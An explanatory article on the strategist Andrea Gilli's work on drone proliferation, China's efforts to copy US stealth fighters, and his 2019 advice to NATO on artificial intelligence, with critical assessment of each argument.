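# Andrea Gilli on Military Technology, NATO and Artificial Intelligence

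## Andrea Gilli's career and the early work on drones, to 2018

Andrea Gilli is an Italian scholar of strategic studies who works on how military technology spreads between states and how much this changes the balance of power. His central claim, developed mostly with his brother Mauro Gilli, is that hardware is only part of military power. A weapon also needs engineers who can make it reliable, a force that has learned to use it, and a network of communications and specialists to support it. These spread slowly, even when the weapon itself is cheap. The brothers first made this argument about drones in the early 2010s, when many specialists expected unmanned aircraft to give poor states and armed groups advanced air power.

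Gilli earned his doctorate at the European University Institute in Florence with a dissertation on armaments cooperation in Europe, and much of the evidence in the early drone papers comes from failed European programmes. He then held postdoctoral fellowships in Prague, at Stanford and at Harvard. By 2018 he was a senior researcher at the NATO Defense College in Rome, the alliance's school for officers and officials. He later moved to the University of St Andrews. According to the NATO Defense College's biographical page, *Andrea Gilli*, he also advises the office of Italy's undersecretary of defence and mentors for DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence innovation. Sources differ on his present title. The NATO Defense College Foundation's *Andrea Gilli* calls him "Professor", while the College itself and the Rome institute IAI's *Andrea Gilli*, a page that lists a book from July 2026, use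 "Lecturer", which seems safer.

### The case for rapid diffusion

Diffusion, in this literature, means the spread of a military technology or practice from the state that first has it to others. Most writers in the early 2010s reasonably expected drones to diffuse fast, because they cost less than manned aircraft, used many commercially available parts, and looked fairly simple. Scholars of international relations already tended to assume that hardware spreads easily in a global economy. Another worry in the debate was that governments would use force more readily with no pilots at risk, according to the Saltzman Institute's announcement of a talk Andrea Gilli gave at Columbia University in 2013, *Should We Fear the Proliferation of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*.

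By 2016 the pessimists could cite more than 80 countries that owned drones, and armed drone strikes by Iraq, Iran, Nigeria and Pakistan. A year later the Washington think tank CNAS (2017) judged that the United States could slow the spread of stealth, protected communications and advanced autonomy, but that basic drone technology had already spread too far to stop. This view is closer to the Gillis' position than the heated argument would suggest. Both camps distinguished basic drones from advanced ones, but they disagreed about how much the basic ones matter.

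### Adoption-capacity theory and the quarrel over suicide bombing

The Gillis started from adoption-capacity theory, developed by Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist and author of *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). According to the theory, whether a force adopts an innovation depends on how much money it requires and how much the organisation must change to use it. Horowitz divided the organisational side into measurable parts, as the Yale Review of International Studies explains in its *Book Review*. A military adapts more easily if it defines its core task broadly, spends more on experiments, and is young, with age counted from the last change of regime or the last major war the state lost.

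The theory alone does not settle how easy drones are to adopt. *The Proliferation of Drone Warfare*, in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, drew on it to suggest that drones might be easier to adopt than other high-tech weapons.

Horowitz had also tested the theory on terrorist groups. Suicide bombing costs little, so adoption should depend mainly on organisation rather than money. Of the 233 groups in the data, 41 had adopted the tactic, and younger groups had done so more often, which Horowitz took as a sign that flexible organisations innovate. The Gillis disputed this in *The Spread of Military Innovations* (2014), an article in *Security Studies*, and again in their *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015).

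Their most damaging criticism is that Horowitz calculated a group's age by subtracting its founding year from 2006, whether or not the group still existed. A group that formed in 1983 and collapsed within a year therefore had an age of 23, while an equally short-lived group from 2005 had an age of 1. The measure reflects when a group appeared, not how set in its ways it had become. 18 of the 41 adopters appeared after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when new groups may have formed with suicide bombing already in mind. The Gillis also argued that management research gives at least as much reason to measure flexibility by size as by age, and that large groups were no less likely to adopt suicide bombing.

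Horowitz had also assumed that every group wanted to use suicide attacks, so any group that didn't adopt them must have been unable to. The Gillis proposed that groups turn to suicide attacks when the enemy is too well protected for ordinary ones. They used the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army as a rough measure of this protection. Groups facing armies that were more mechanised adopted suicide attacks more often. Once the Gillis included this incentive, the variable representing flexibility was not statistically significant in seven of nine models.

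Horowitz objected that suicide bombers mostly hit static targets such as police stations, and that counting tanks reveals little about such targets. The Gillis admitted that they had not shown a link between the two. They replied that a state that armours its patrols is unlikely to leave its bases exposed, and that 76.7% of suicide attacks struck security or political targets. This argument is plausible but indirect, and their criticism of Horowitz's test is better supported than their alternative explanation. They did not reject the theory altogether. They called the book a cornerstone of the field and said that organisational obstacles do constrain military innovation in general, including drones.

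### "The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?"

In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), also published in *Security Studies*, the Gillis kept the organisational constraint and added an industrial and an infrastructural one.

The industrial constraint applies before a state has a weapon to adopt. To design and build an advanced weapon, a country needs laboratories, test ranges and production plants, along with experience that it cannot easily borrow from other industries. The infrastructural constraint comes from management research on complements, the people, data links, infrastructure and skills without which a new technology is of little use. Andrea Gilli had explained the idea in *Drones for Europe* (2013), a brief for the European Union Institute for Security Studies, by noting that cars require streets and mobile phones need cellular networks. A 2014 draft of the article, which the law professor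 Kenneth Anderson (2014) excerpted in *Readings*, argues that even if the other side is right that advanced components are cheap and available to everyone, a state must still combine them into a working aircraft and then support it.

The article covers three types of drone:

- Loitering attack munitions circle over an area until a target appears, then dive into it.
- Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance drones stay up for many hours and send back what their sensors collect.
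- Unmanned combat aerial vehicles are pilotless strike aircraft, the most ambitious of the three.

The Gillis found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt such machines. The record is fullest for surveillance drones. *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016), an essay for The Diplomat, recounts how France set out in the late 1990s to match American and Israeli models, then gave up in 2013 and bought the American Reaper. The 2013 brief lists France's failed joint programmes: EuroMALE with the Netherlands, Talarion with Germany and Spain, and Telemos with Britain. Germany also abandoned its Euro Hawk. Europe had researched combat drones and built demonstrators, including the French-led nEUROn and the British Taranis, but had none in service. For loitering munitions, the 2014 draft cites China, which turned to Israel to upgrade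 its Harpys, but Washington forced Israel to back out.

Organisational problems slowed even the countries that had good aircraft. Israel had flown drones since the 1970s, but according to the Gillis, its forces learned to exploit them fully only after performing poorly against Hezbollah in 2006. The United States had more flying hours than any other country but still attributed about 40% of its drone crashes to human error, and Iraq's first drone strike killed Iraqi soldiers.

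The Gillis concluded that if rich states with strong arms industries struggled with drones, other states would struggle more. This inference calls for caution because the 2013 brief attributes Europe's failures partly to thin funding and to governments protecting national firms, neither of which has much to do with how difficult a drone is to build. A poorer state with one determined manufacturer and modest requirements might not have the same problems.

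### One drone, from airframe to intelligence

The Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, shows what the Gillis meant by complements. It flies at around 18,000 metres for 28 to 36 hours. To fly across a border, or even within its own country, it needs rules and systems that let a pilotless aircraft share airspace with other aircraft. It also needs sensors, radar and infrared cameras good enough to replace a pilot's eyes.

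A drone's images are useful only once they reach the ground. A radio link is enough within line of sight, but at long range the drone needs a satellite, and a military communications satellite programme costs billions of dollars, including launches and ground terminals. According to the 2013 brief, a single Global Hawk uses five times the satellite bandwidth that the whole American military used in the 1991 Gulf War. Andrea and Mauro Gilli (2016) add in *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?*, an excerpt from their article, that the United States could not fly more than two Global Hawks at once over regions such as Central Asia.

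Each high-end drone of this kind requires 300 to 600 specialists on the ground in communications, computers and software. Analysts must interpret the pictures, and a command centre must sort the results and pass them to units that can act on them. The military must also have decided beforehand which service controls the aircraft and who may request surveillance of which areas. Destroying what the drone finds requires strike aircraft within reach. In the 2003 Iraq war all of this was in place, and the Global Hawk helped to find and destroy 40% of Iraqi tanks while flying 3% of the surveillance missions. The Gillis argue that without this support it would have given no tangible advantage.

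The example is strong because it is extreme. Douglas Quenqua (2013) reported in *Drone Onward* that when Andrea Gilli presented the argument at Columbia, a researcher named Abraham Wagner objected that Israel had been running drones "forever without a satellite infrastructure". Gilli answered that anyone can build something with a cheap camera, but that it will not affect the balance of power. Wagner still had a point, because how many complements a drone needs depends on the kind of war its owner has in mind. The Gillis themselves put the reach of a drone without satellites at roughly 100 kilometres, which is a crippling limit for a country that fights on other continents but much less of one for a country at war with its neighbour.

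Andrea Gilli still saw military value in drones. The 2013 brief predicted that combat drones would reshape air warfare and urged European governments to invest. In *Drones for Europe - Revisited* (2014), he called drones a revolutionary technology and proposed that Europe scrap its helicopters and buy drones instead, which he admitted was extreme. Drones could be revolutionary and still spread slowly, since a very powerful technology may benefit only those who reorganise around it.

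The Gillis concluded that the United States should sell drones to its allies more freely, because sales would do little to upset international security and would discourage allies from building rival products. Anderson agreed, but pointed out that a buyer without satellites would in effect be leasing access to the American network and would depend on American consent whenever it wanted to fly its drones. He added that such a complex network gives an enemy many places to attack.

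### The Chinese stealth drone at Zhuhai

In November 2018 China showed a mockup of a stealth drone, the CH-7, at its Zhuhai air show. It looked much like the American X-47B demonstrator, and some commentators concluded that China had caught up with the United States or overtaken it. Andrea and Mauro Gilli (2018) replied in *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?*, published by the website War on the Rocks, that observers can learn almost nothing from looking at a mockup. A photograph doesn't show the sensors, the software or how the aircraft fuses its data. Stealth does depend on shape, but even that can't be judged by eye, apart from obvious mistakes.

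They focus mostly on software. At 5.9 defects per thousand lines, a rate they describe as relatively small, a program of one million lines contains 5,900 defects, and a modern fighter runs on several million lines. An autonomous drone needs even more code, including code that can make decisions in context. Spying is of limited help because much of the necessary skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain by experience and cannot fully write down. The brothers' 2019 article on imitation develops this argument. They also argue that even if China had a working CH-7, it would add little, since a network performs only as well as its weakest node.

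The essay is convincing as a warning against judging capability from a display model. It is less informative about China, because the Gillis say they do not know how advanced Chinese industry is, and their evidence of trouble comes from a different aircraft, the J-20 fighter. The claim about the weakest node also seems too strong, since a force can sometimes route around a poor link or choose missions that do not need it.

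### What later events could test

The Gillis' general forecast was that drones of various kinds would go on spreading, but that only the wealthiest and most advanced countries would field ones able to affect the global distribution of power. Their essay for The Diplomat is more exposed, because it commits itself on particular countries and weapons:

- Turkey had not managed to build its own equivalent of the Predator, by then a twenty-year-old design, and Iran had a long record of displaying fake weapons. Neither counted as evidence of catching up.
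- Russia could strike only stationary targets with drones, and the Gillis saw little reason to expect quick improvement.
- Most countries could use drones only against enemies without basic air defences, or after winning control of the air. Wars between states fought with drones were not viable then or in the near future.
- Simple countermeasures, down to rifle fire and off-the-shelf software, would blunt even a large arsenal.
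- Armed groups would do better with mortars and car bombs, which gave more for the money.

The Gillis found support in a forthcoming article by Horowitz, Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann. The three also wrote an essay titled *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think* (2016).

The specific claims are easier to check than the general one, which depends on what counts as "combat-effective". If a drone qualifies only when it has satellites and hundreds of specialists behind it, the forecast is true almost by definition, and a cheap drone that destroys a tank does not count against it. Michael Kreuzer, who applied Horowitz's theory to the same question in 2014, distinguished strategic drones from tactical ones. According to Kreuzer's *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare – A Ten Year Review*, the forecast was that strategic drones would spread little and tactical drones would spread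 widely, as an important addition to ordinary forces. The Gillis also allowed for the spread of tactical drones, but expected it to have little effect.

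## "Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet": the argument, its critics and Chinese fighters since 2019

Three months after the Zhuhai air show, Andrea and Mauro Gilli (2019) published the theory behind their scepticism in the journal *International Security*. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, they asked whether a rising power can cheaply copy the best American weapons, and how much cyber espionage helps.

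The Gillis argue that countries can catch up cheaply by copying foreign weapons only under two conditions, and that the complexity of modern weapons has made both much harder to meet. The follower must be able to acquire the skills and facilities for using foreign designs without enormous effort, and the leader's know-how must reach it before the weapon goes out of date. The great powers of 1900 met both conditions. Scholars of international relations had mostly assumed that copying is easy. They relied on the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron's idea of the advantage of backwardness, in which the leader pays for the research and the dead ends, and the follower copies what worked and spends the savings on improving it.

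### How complexity protects the leader

A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands by the 1950s and about 300,000 by the 2010s. Onboard software grew from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 Phantom of 1958 to 1.7 million in the F-22 and 5.6 million in the F-35. Any part can interfere with others, sometimes in ways that are hard to foresee. In the brothers' interview with Franz-Stefan Gady for The Diplomat, Mauro Gilli gave the example of a perfect component that may corrode early because of an electrochemical reaction with the part next to it. The Gillis see the central difficulty as systems integration, which means making many advanced components work together reliably in one weapon.

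A machine with n parts has n(n−1)/2 possible pairs of parts. By this calculation, which does not come from the article, 300 parts form 44,850 pairs and 300,000 parts form about 45 billion, roughly a million times as many. The parts in most pairs never affect each other, and engineers group parts into modules to keep it that way, although the Gillis maintain that a modern fighter does not divide neatly into modules. They also write that incompatibilities grow "exponentially", but this calculation does not support that, because the number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of parts.

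To copy such a machine, a country needs absorptive capacity, meaning the laboratories, factories, skilled staff and accumulated knowledge to understand and reproduce someone else's technology. Early in the twentieth century, ordinary industry supplied most of this capacity. During the First World War, car makers used their existing machinery and know-how to start making aircraft and tanks, and Rolls-Royce delivered a reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering the business.

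The Gillis argue that the requirement has since become larger and more specific to weapons, so that a strong civilian industry no longer helps much. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil a stealth aircraft's low radar signature, and few other industries work to that standard. The Soviet Union learned from the Walker spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but its milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them.

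Japan's experience illustrates the change. In 1905 its navy sailed mostly in British-built warships, but by 1913 it had commissioned two battleships that were faster and larger than their British counterparts. In the 1980s and 1990s Japan was a world leader in high technology and had worked with the United States on weapons for decades. Yet its F-2 fighter was no better than the American F-16C it was based on, and cost at least twice as much.

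The Gillis argue that espionage is only limited help in overcoming these obstacles, because even a finished design leaves out much of what its makers know. Some of that knowledge is tacit, such as an experienced worker's sense that one detail will be easier to manufacture than another. It is also spread across a large organisation. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, the first stealth fighter, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so a single defector could reveal only a fraction of what they knew. Mauro Gilli told Gady that stolen plans may also be out of date or contain instructions that make no sense to an outsider.

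In the article's best example, which involves no espionage, the United States wanted to refurbish some of its nuclear warheads but could not reproduce a material code-named Fogbank that it had made itself in the 1980s. Few records of the process existed, and almost all the staff who understood it had left. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million.

### Battleships and stealth fighters

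The Gillis tested the theory on two rising powers that tried to match the leading weapon of their day. Imperial Germany copied the British battleship Dreadnought, and China tried to copy the American F-22 stealth fighter. They chose China because it had nearly everything that should make copying easy, so if it still struggled, the conventional view was probably wrong. China's economy grew by 3,092% between 1991 and 2017, against 88% for Germany between 1890 and 1916. China also had joint ventures with Western aerospace companies and used cyber espionage more than any other country.

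Germany was badly placed to respond when Dreadnought entered service in 1906. Its navy had ignored intelligence about the new ship, kept using obsolete designs until late 1905 and obstructed German research on turbines. It still caught up within three to five years. By 1910–11 German firms were building modern turbines, and six inches of Krupp's armour protected a ship about as well as eight inches of armour from its British rival. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hit their targets, which the Gillis take as a sign that the technology was about equal. Hit rates are only rough evidence because they also depend on training, visibility and tactics, but the turbines and armour support the same conclusion.

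China had much more help. Its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011, including designs of American stealth fighters. It obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia in 1999, and it spent about $22 billion developing a fighter engine between 2010 and 2015. China commissioned the J-20 in 2017, about twenty years after the programme began.

The Gillis judged the J-20 inferior to the F-22. Its sides and rear were less stealthy, and its canards, small wings ahead of the main ones, made it easier for radar to detect from the front. Its engines were stopgaps, first Russian and then older Chinese models. With them, the aircraft could neither cruise efficiently at supersonic speed nor steer by redirecting the engines' thrust. The engine China intended for the J-20 had exploded in a ground test in 2015.

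China's older fighters support the paper's argument. The J-11 is a version of the Russian Su-27, which China had assembled under licence with Russian training. At one point the J-11's Chinese engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours of flight, compared with 400 hours for the original engines. Lack of access to the design is unlikely to explain this difference.

The argument about the J-20's electronics is much weaker. Little public information existed about its radar and sensor software, so the Gillis reasoned from reported problems with its flight controls. They also argued that a country that had failed to copy the airframe and engines was unlikely to have done better with the more difficult software, but this assumes part of what they set out to prove.

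### Did copying save money?

The Gillis also compare prices, citing an estimate of $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and about $143 million for an F-22. They conclude that copying saved China only 14 to 20%, but their figures imply a saving of about 16% at the higher Chinese price and 30% at the lower one, and 30% is harder to dismiss as unimpressive. Neither range is a good measure of what copying saves, because lower Chinese wages may explain part of the difference and a country that copies should save mainly on research and development, not on building each aircraft.

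The Gillis also draw a comparison with the F-22. In 2017, six years after production stopped, the US Air Force estimated that restarting it would alone cost about $10 billion, or 25% of the procurement cost of 194 aircraft. The Gillis treat this as the easiest imaginable case of imitation, since the copier had designed and built the original. It shows that production skills decay quickly even in the country that has them. But with the design already paid for, adding a quarter to the procurement cost is still probably far cheaper than developing the aircraft from scratch.

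### The critics

Robert Farley, a professor who discussed the article in three pieces for The Diplomat, thought it could overturn the accepted view of how military technology spreads. In the first, he pointed out that realists, who explain world politics by competition for power and security, have long assumed that weapons spread fairly smoothly among great powers. Theories of power transition, about rising states overtaking the leader, also look different if the leader's technological advantage is growing.

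Farley objected that China, though behind the United States in stealth, was ahead of everyone else. The Gillis replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* that stealth has spread remarkably little. A Soviet physicist published the science of reducing radar reflections in 1962, and the F-117 entered service in the 1980s, yet no other country had fielded an equal of the F-22 or the B-2 bomber. They added that being second may count for little, because small flaws let the enemy's radar detect an aircraft from further away.

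The Gillis are right that advanced military technology spreads slowly, but the value of a less advanced fighter depends on the opponent. Imperfect stealth may be a serious handicap against American fighters and still a large advantage over an air force that has no stealth aircraft. The Gillis accepted that tactics and electronic warfare can partly make up for weaker stealth.

The brothers also argued against Michael Horowitz, whose adoption-capacity theory they had used in their work on drones. They quoted his warning that closer ties with commercial industry could make military technology increasingly "lootable", so that armed forces could quickly reverse-engineer foreign systems. They replied that the most advanced weapons depend on technologies such as stealth that have no commercial use, and must work in conditions that no commercial product faces. Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh continued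 the dispute with the Gillis in a *Correspondence* (2019) in the same journal.

Mauro Gilli told Gady that the most common objection was that a state with enough political will can find a way to catch up. He replied that money cannot quickly buy experience. He said China had worked on this type of engine since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion in a decade, yet its most advanced engines still exploded in tests. Gady also asked whether complexity was becoming a burden, given that China can threaten a $13 billion aircraft carrier with missiles that cost around a million dollars each. Mauro Gilli called this a valid objection, but noted that China was also building carriers, fighters and submarines, which it presumably would not do if it thought missiles were enough.

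The Diplomat's *Why China's Technology Theft Poses a Bigger Challenge* (2020) is harder for the Gillis to answer because it largely accepts their theory. It cites them on why Soviet theft often failed, then argues that China can make better use of what it steals because its economy is more dynamic and its companies and universities take part in global supply chains and research. In the Gillis' terms, China has more absorptive capacity than the Soviet Union did, and their theory doesn't rule out its gaining more.

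### A ship compared with an aircraft

Two cases are few for such a general theory, and these two differ in more than complexity. Germany in 1906 was already a leading industrial country with excellent steel and chemicals. When China began work on a stealth fighter, the only combat aircraft it had experience producing were Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. The Gillis count China's rapid growth as an advantage, but growth of 3,092% also reflects how poor the country was at the start. China may have taken longer partly because it started further behind. The comparison between Japan's battleships and its F-2 avoids some of this problem, but it takes up only a few lines of the article.

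The public evidence on the J-20 is also thin. The Gillis rely on anonymous sources, press reports and outside experts, and they base part of their case against its stealth on its visible shape, a kind of judgement they had warned against in their essay on the CH-7. They evidently regarded the canards as an obvious mistake, but a designer might reasonably accept less stealth in exchange for manoeuvrability.

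### Chinese fighters from 2019 to 2026

China has since built the J-20 in large numbers. In *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?*, Thomas Newdick (2026) collected the main estimates. The estimates differ slightly in what they cover, so the series is only approximate.

| Date | J-20s | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | About 50 | Western estimates, probably including pre-production aircraft |
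| Early 2023 | At least 150 | Front-line fleet, according to the International Institute for Strategic Studies |
| Mid-2024 | About 195 | Satellite images analysed by the defence publisher Janes |
| Autumn 2025 | 300 | Serial number on an aircraft |
| Mid-2026 | About 500 | Deliveries, according to Andreas Rupprecht, who follows Chinese military aviation |

The United States has 185 F-22s, of which 143 are assigned to combat, though it also flies the newer F-35.

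In *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, a paper for the London defence institute RUSI, Justin Bronk estimates that J-20 production rose from about 20 a year in 2020 to 120 a year in late 2025. He expects China to have around 1,000 J-20s by 2030. At 120 a year, China would have added about 100 aircraft between autumn 2025 and mid-2026, not 200. Either production has risen again or the estimates do not quite match.

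The aircraft has improved too. Bronk describes the J-20s of 2020 as relatively immature and the current J-20A as technologically mature. Chinese engines have replaced the Russian ones, but the WS-15, the powerful engine China had wanted for the J-20 from the beginning, took longer. In September 2025, eight years after the J-20 entered service, The Aviationist (2025) reported that the WS-15 had at best just begun serial production and might not match the leading Western engines. Political will and money eventually produced the engine, as the critics had expected, but it took as long as the Gillis had warned.

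China has a second, smaller stealth fighter, the J-35, which Bronk believed was still in low-rate production in late 2025. It comes in land-based and naval versions and will probably draw on the J-20's electronics and weapons. If experience matters as much as the Gillis think, a country that has already built one stealth fighter should find the next one easier.

China's air-to-air missiles are harder to reconcile with the article's picture of a country that lags behind. According to RUSI, the PL-15 and PL-17 have a significantly longer range than their American and European equivalents. The PL-15 entered service around 2015, before the Gillis wrote. In May 2025 Pakistan used the export version, fired from non-stealth Chinese J-10C fighters, to hit several Indian fighters at very long range. The PL-15 also carries its own advanced radar, so it hardly fits the Gillis' example of missiles as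 comparatively cheap and unsophisticated weapons.

Bronk's account of air defences only partly supports the theory. He says Chinese surface-to-air missiles have more sophisticated sensors and guidance than Russian ones because China's electronics and software industry is stronger. This suggests that broad industrial strength still carries over into weapons more than the Gillis allowed. But he also thinks the Chinese systems may be less mature, because China lacks Russia's combat data. The Gillis say a latecomer cannot acquire such experience quickly.

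American officials still put their own technology ahead. According to Janes, the Pentagon's annual report of December 2024 found that China had not reached the American level. Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the US Air Force, told Howard Altman (2026) in *How China's Stealth Technology Stacks Up* that American technology was generally more sophisticated. But he called the new Chinese aircraft very capable and said he did not know whether they were quite as good.

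### What would refute the theory

The Gillis claimed that a rising power cannot copy the best weapons in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost, not that China was destined to fail. Their theory would have been wrong if China had used stolen plans to build an equal of the F-22 in five years for much less than the Americans spent, but it is compatible with China succeeding after decades of heavy spending.

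"Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" is well supported on how long catching up takes. China began work on the J-20 in the late 1990s, and the engine it wanted for the fighter was only reaching serial production in 2025, twenty years after the F-22 entered service. The evidence on cost is much weaker, because there is no reliable public figure for the whole J-20 programme. In December 2026 CBS News reported a consultancy's finding that China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States (*China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*). That finding is consistent with China having succeeded at great expense, but the total includes far more than fighters.

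The forecast the Gillis drew from the theory has held up less well. In 2019 Andrea Gilli told Gady that globalisation and digital technology would not deprive the American defence industry of its advantage "anytime soon". The industry may still have the better technology, but the military advantage has shrunk. RUSI concludes that the traditional Western edge in the air is "no longer guaranteed" in the Indo-Pacific. An American general predicted in 2025 that by 2027 China would have twelve modern fighters for every American one stationed in the western Pacific, and five stealth fighters for every three American ones, according to Newdick. Slow imitation gave the United States time, but China still built a very large force once it had learned how.

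In December 2024 China began flying two next-generation tailless combat aircraft, which Western analysts call the J-36 and the J-50 or J-XDS. Andrew Erickson (2024), a specialist on the Chinese military, saw many features of the latest stealth designs in them. FlightGlobal reported that the Pentagon thinks they could be operational by 2035. The United States is still developing the F-47, its successor to the F-22, so this time China has no finished American fighter to copy. If the Chinese aircraft enter service at about the same time as the F-47 and perform as well, the theory of imitation will not explain it, although the Gillis' emphasis on accumulated experience might.

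## Advice to NATO on artificial intelligence, 2019 to 2020, and what NATO did

The Gillis' argument about stealth fighters rests on how hard complex machines are to build. Artificial intelligence seemed different to many analysts because companies develop it for civilian customers and software costs almost nothing to copy. Andrea Gilli addressed this issue in *Preparing for "NATO-mation"* (2019), a policy brief that the NATO Defense College published in the same month as the article on China.

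Gilli expected processors to add more computing power within a few years than in all of human history. He thought the results could be transformative but doubted that they would come suddenly. The brief responds to three fears: that AI would quickly move wealth from some countries to others, that it would upset the military balance, and that machines would turn crises into wars. Gilli concluded that NATO should embrace the technology and begin a deliberate transformation, which he called "NATO-mation", for the age of intelligent machines.

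### A rapid shift of economic power

Gilli argued that AI could rapidly shift economic power only if it changed the sources of wealth quickly and only some countries could adapt in time.

Technologies rarely meet the first condition. The steam engine took about 100 years to have its full effect. Modern computers appeared in the early 1950s but did not noticeably affect productivity statistics until the mid-1990s. New technologies sometimes need improvements in other technologies, infrastructure and changes in people's habits before they have their full effect. If AI resembles steam or the computer, its economic effects will be enormous but slow to appear.

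Gilli conceded that electricity and the fuel engine took effect much faster, and for such cases he relied on the second condition. He reasoned that a technology with massive and immediate effects must have become available very quickly, so there is little risk of falling behind. A government that invests heavily in it may even end up subsidising its competitors.

This step is weaker and fits poorly with Gilli's own work on drones, where he argued that a machine is of little use without its complements. By that reasoning, two countries with access to the same AI could gain very different amounts from it, and the one with more engineers and better infrastructure could pull ahead. Gilli accepted that some countries might resist a technology for cultural reasons and that some armed forces might not understand it, but he attributed this to the adopters, not the technology. He may be right, but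 a country can fall behind in either case.

### A lead that nobody can keep

The military fear was that AI would let any country catch up with its adversaries or even overtake them. Gilli replied that these two worries contradict each other. If anyone can easily turn commercial AI into military power, nobody can keep an advantage for long, because competitors will copy or counter it.

This argument counters the worry that rivals will overtake NATO, but not the worry that they will catch up. NATO already had the lead in 2019, so a technology that gives nobody a lasting advantage could still end that lead. A short-lived advantage can also matter a great deal if a war happens while it lasts.

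Gilli's dilemma also assumes that a powerful technology soon becomes available to everyone. AI could instead have rapid effects while a few firms or states control the best models. The Tallinn think tank ICDS described something close to this in *Europeanising NATO* (November 2026). It found the United States dominant in both the AI industry and the military use of AI, and urged European allies to make sure they could use advanced models without American help. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, from the same month, describes a programme that gives advanced cybersecurity models to "trusted defenders", so the company decides who may use them. While such control lasts, whoever has the best models may hold a lead that others cannot quickly close. How long it lasts depends on how fast rivals can build equivalent models, which is an empirical question.

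Gilli's other arguments deal better with the worry about catching up. As with drones, he pointed to the need for tactical skill and to simple countermeasures, which can defeat commercial products because those products aren't designed for combat. Small software errors can be catastrophic. A mistake in automatic path control, for instance, can take a vessel below its maximum depth or an aircraft above its ceiling. An enemy can also feed a system corrupted data. He therefore expected competent armed forces to deploy intelligent machines only gradually, as they solved these problems.

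His historical example is the French navy, which tried in the mid-nineteenth century to offset British superiority with new technology. Steam engines freed its ships from the wind but limited how far they could go. Iron hulls could not stay afloat when hit, and explosive shells had a shorter range than solid shot. According to Gilli, these technologies transformed naval warfare once they matured, but that took almost a century.

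The example is good evidence that new technology brings awkward trade-offs, but weaker evidence about timing. Japan was already fighting with armoured steamships by 1905, some fifty years after the French effort, so "almost a century" makes sense only if counted from much earlier steamers. Navies also take decades to replace their ships, whereas armed forces can sometimes install new software on machines they already own, though testing it and training people to use it may still be slow.

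### Escalation by machines and by their advice

On the third fear, Gilli first noted that military automation is old. Late nineteenth-century torpedoes corrected their own depth and course, and naval guns soon had mechanical fire control. Automation replaces people but also creates work for them, as drones had done for image analysts.

Gilli called it reasonable to worry that algorithms might misread signals and draw countries into an escalating confrontation. But he considered the danger remote because it would require autonomous systems that had proved themselves in battle, could defeat most countermeasures and had all the necessary complements. He thought countries would struggle to meet those conditions.

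The torpedo is not a close comparison, because its automatic devices only kept it on course after a sailor had chosen the target, while the fear about AI is about machines that interpret what an enemy intends. A system can also cause a crisis without working well, since a badly tested one may be more likely to mistake an exercise for an attack. Even if competent forces wait, as Gilli expects, an incompetent or desperate force might not.

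The argument hardly applies to AI that advises commanders, because software that sorts intelligence and suggests a response doesn't have to survive on a battlefield and needs far fewer complements than a robotic aircraft. NATO was also discussing this kind of AI. Steven Hill, NATO's legal adviser until February 2020, wrote in *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation* (2020) that autonomous weapons attracted less attention within the alliance than more ordinary uses in intelligence analysis and cyber defence. He thought AI could help allies keep up with a fast-moving situation, but saw a risk that it would create pressure to act too soon. Faster decisions might seem to be outside the political control of the North Atlantic Council, where the allies decide by consensus, and others might misinterpret them or see them as escalatory.

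Later research published by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, supports this concern. It identified humans as the most vulnerable element of military AI because they can be deceived, are prone to cognitive bias, and are likely to lose skills as machines take over more tasks. It also found that people can make worse decisions when they have less time. Keeping a human in charge is therefore only a partial safeguard if the machine supplies both the information about a crisis and the sense of urgency.

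### Russia and the arms race

Gilli told NATO not to worry about an AI arms race. He suggested that Vladimir Putin, who had described AI as a key to controlling the world, might have wanted to slow NATO down by spreading panic, because Russia lacked the technological base to compete. Gilli wrote that if Russia really meant to divert money from its nuclear weapons, missiles and submarines to "unproven, unreliable and combat-ineffective technologies", NATO should probably encourage it.

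The theory about Putin's motives is speculative, since panic could just as easily have led NATO to spend more. Russia also did not make the trade that Gilli hoped for. Petrelli, in a chapter on military-technological competition between NATO and Russia from 2001 to 2024, describes a state-led Russian effort that upgraded older systems while giving priority to hypersonic weapons, autonomy and AI. But Petrelli concludes that NATO kept its overall superiority throughout, which supports Gilli's broader judgement. Petrelli attributes this lead largely to sustained American investment and experience rather than better innovation across the alliance, which is less reassuring for Europe.

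Russia was also an easy test for the argument that a rival lacks the technological base. That argument is much weaker when applied to China, which the brief does not discuss, although Hill noted that China had made major advances in AI and that NATO's leaders were paying it increasing attention.

### The publications of December 2019

Ten months after the brief, the NATO Defense College published *The Brain and the Processor* (2019), a volume on the challenges of human-machine interaction that Gilli edited. Antonio Missiroli, then NATO's assistant secretary general for emerging security challenges, wrote the foreword. He cited the futurist Roy Amara's law that people overestimate a new technology's effects in the short term and underestimate them in the long term. Gilli's account of steam and computers fits this pattern.

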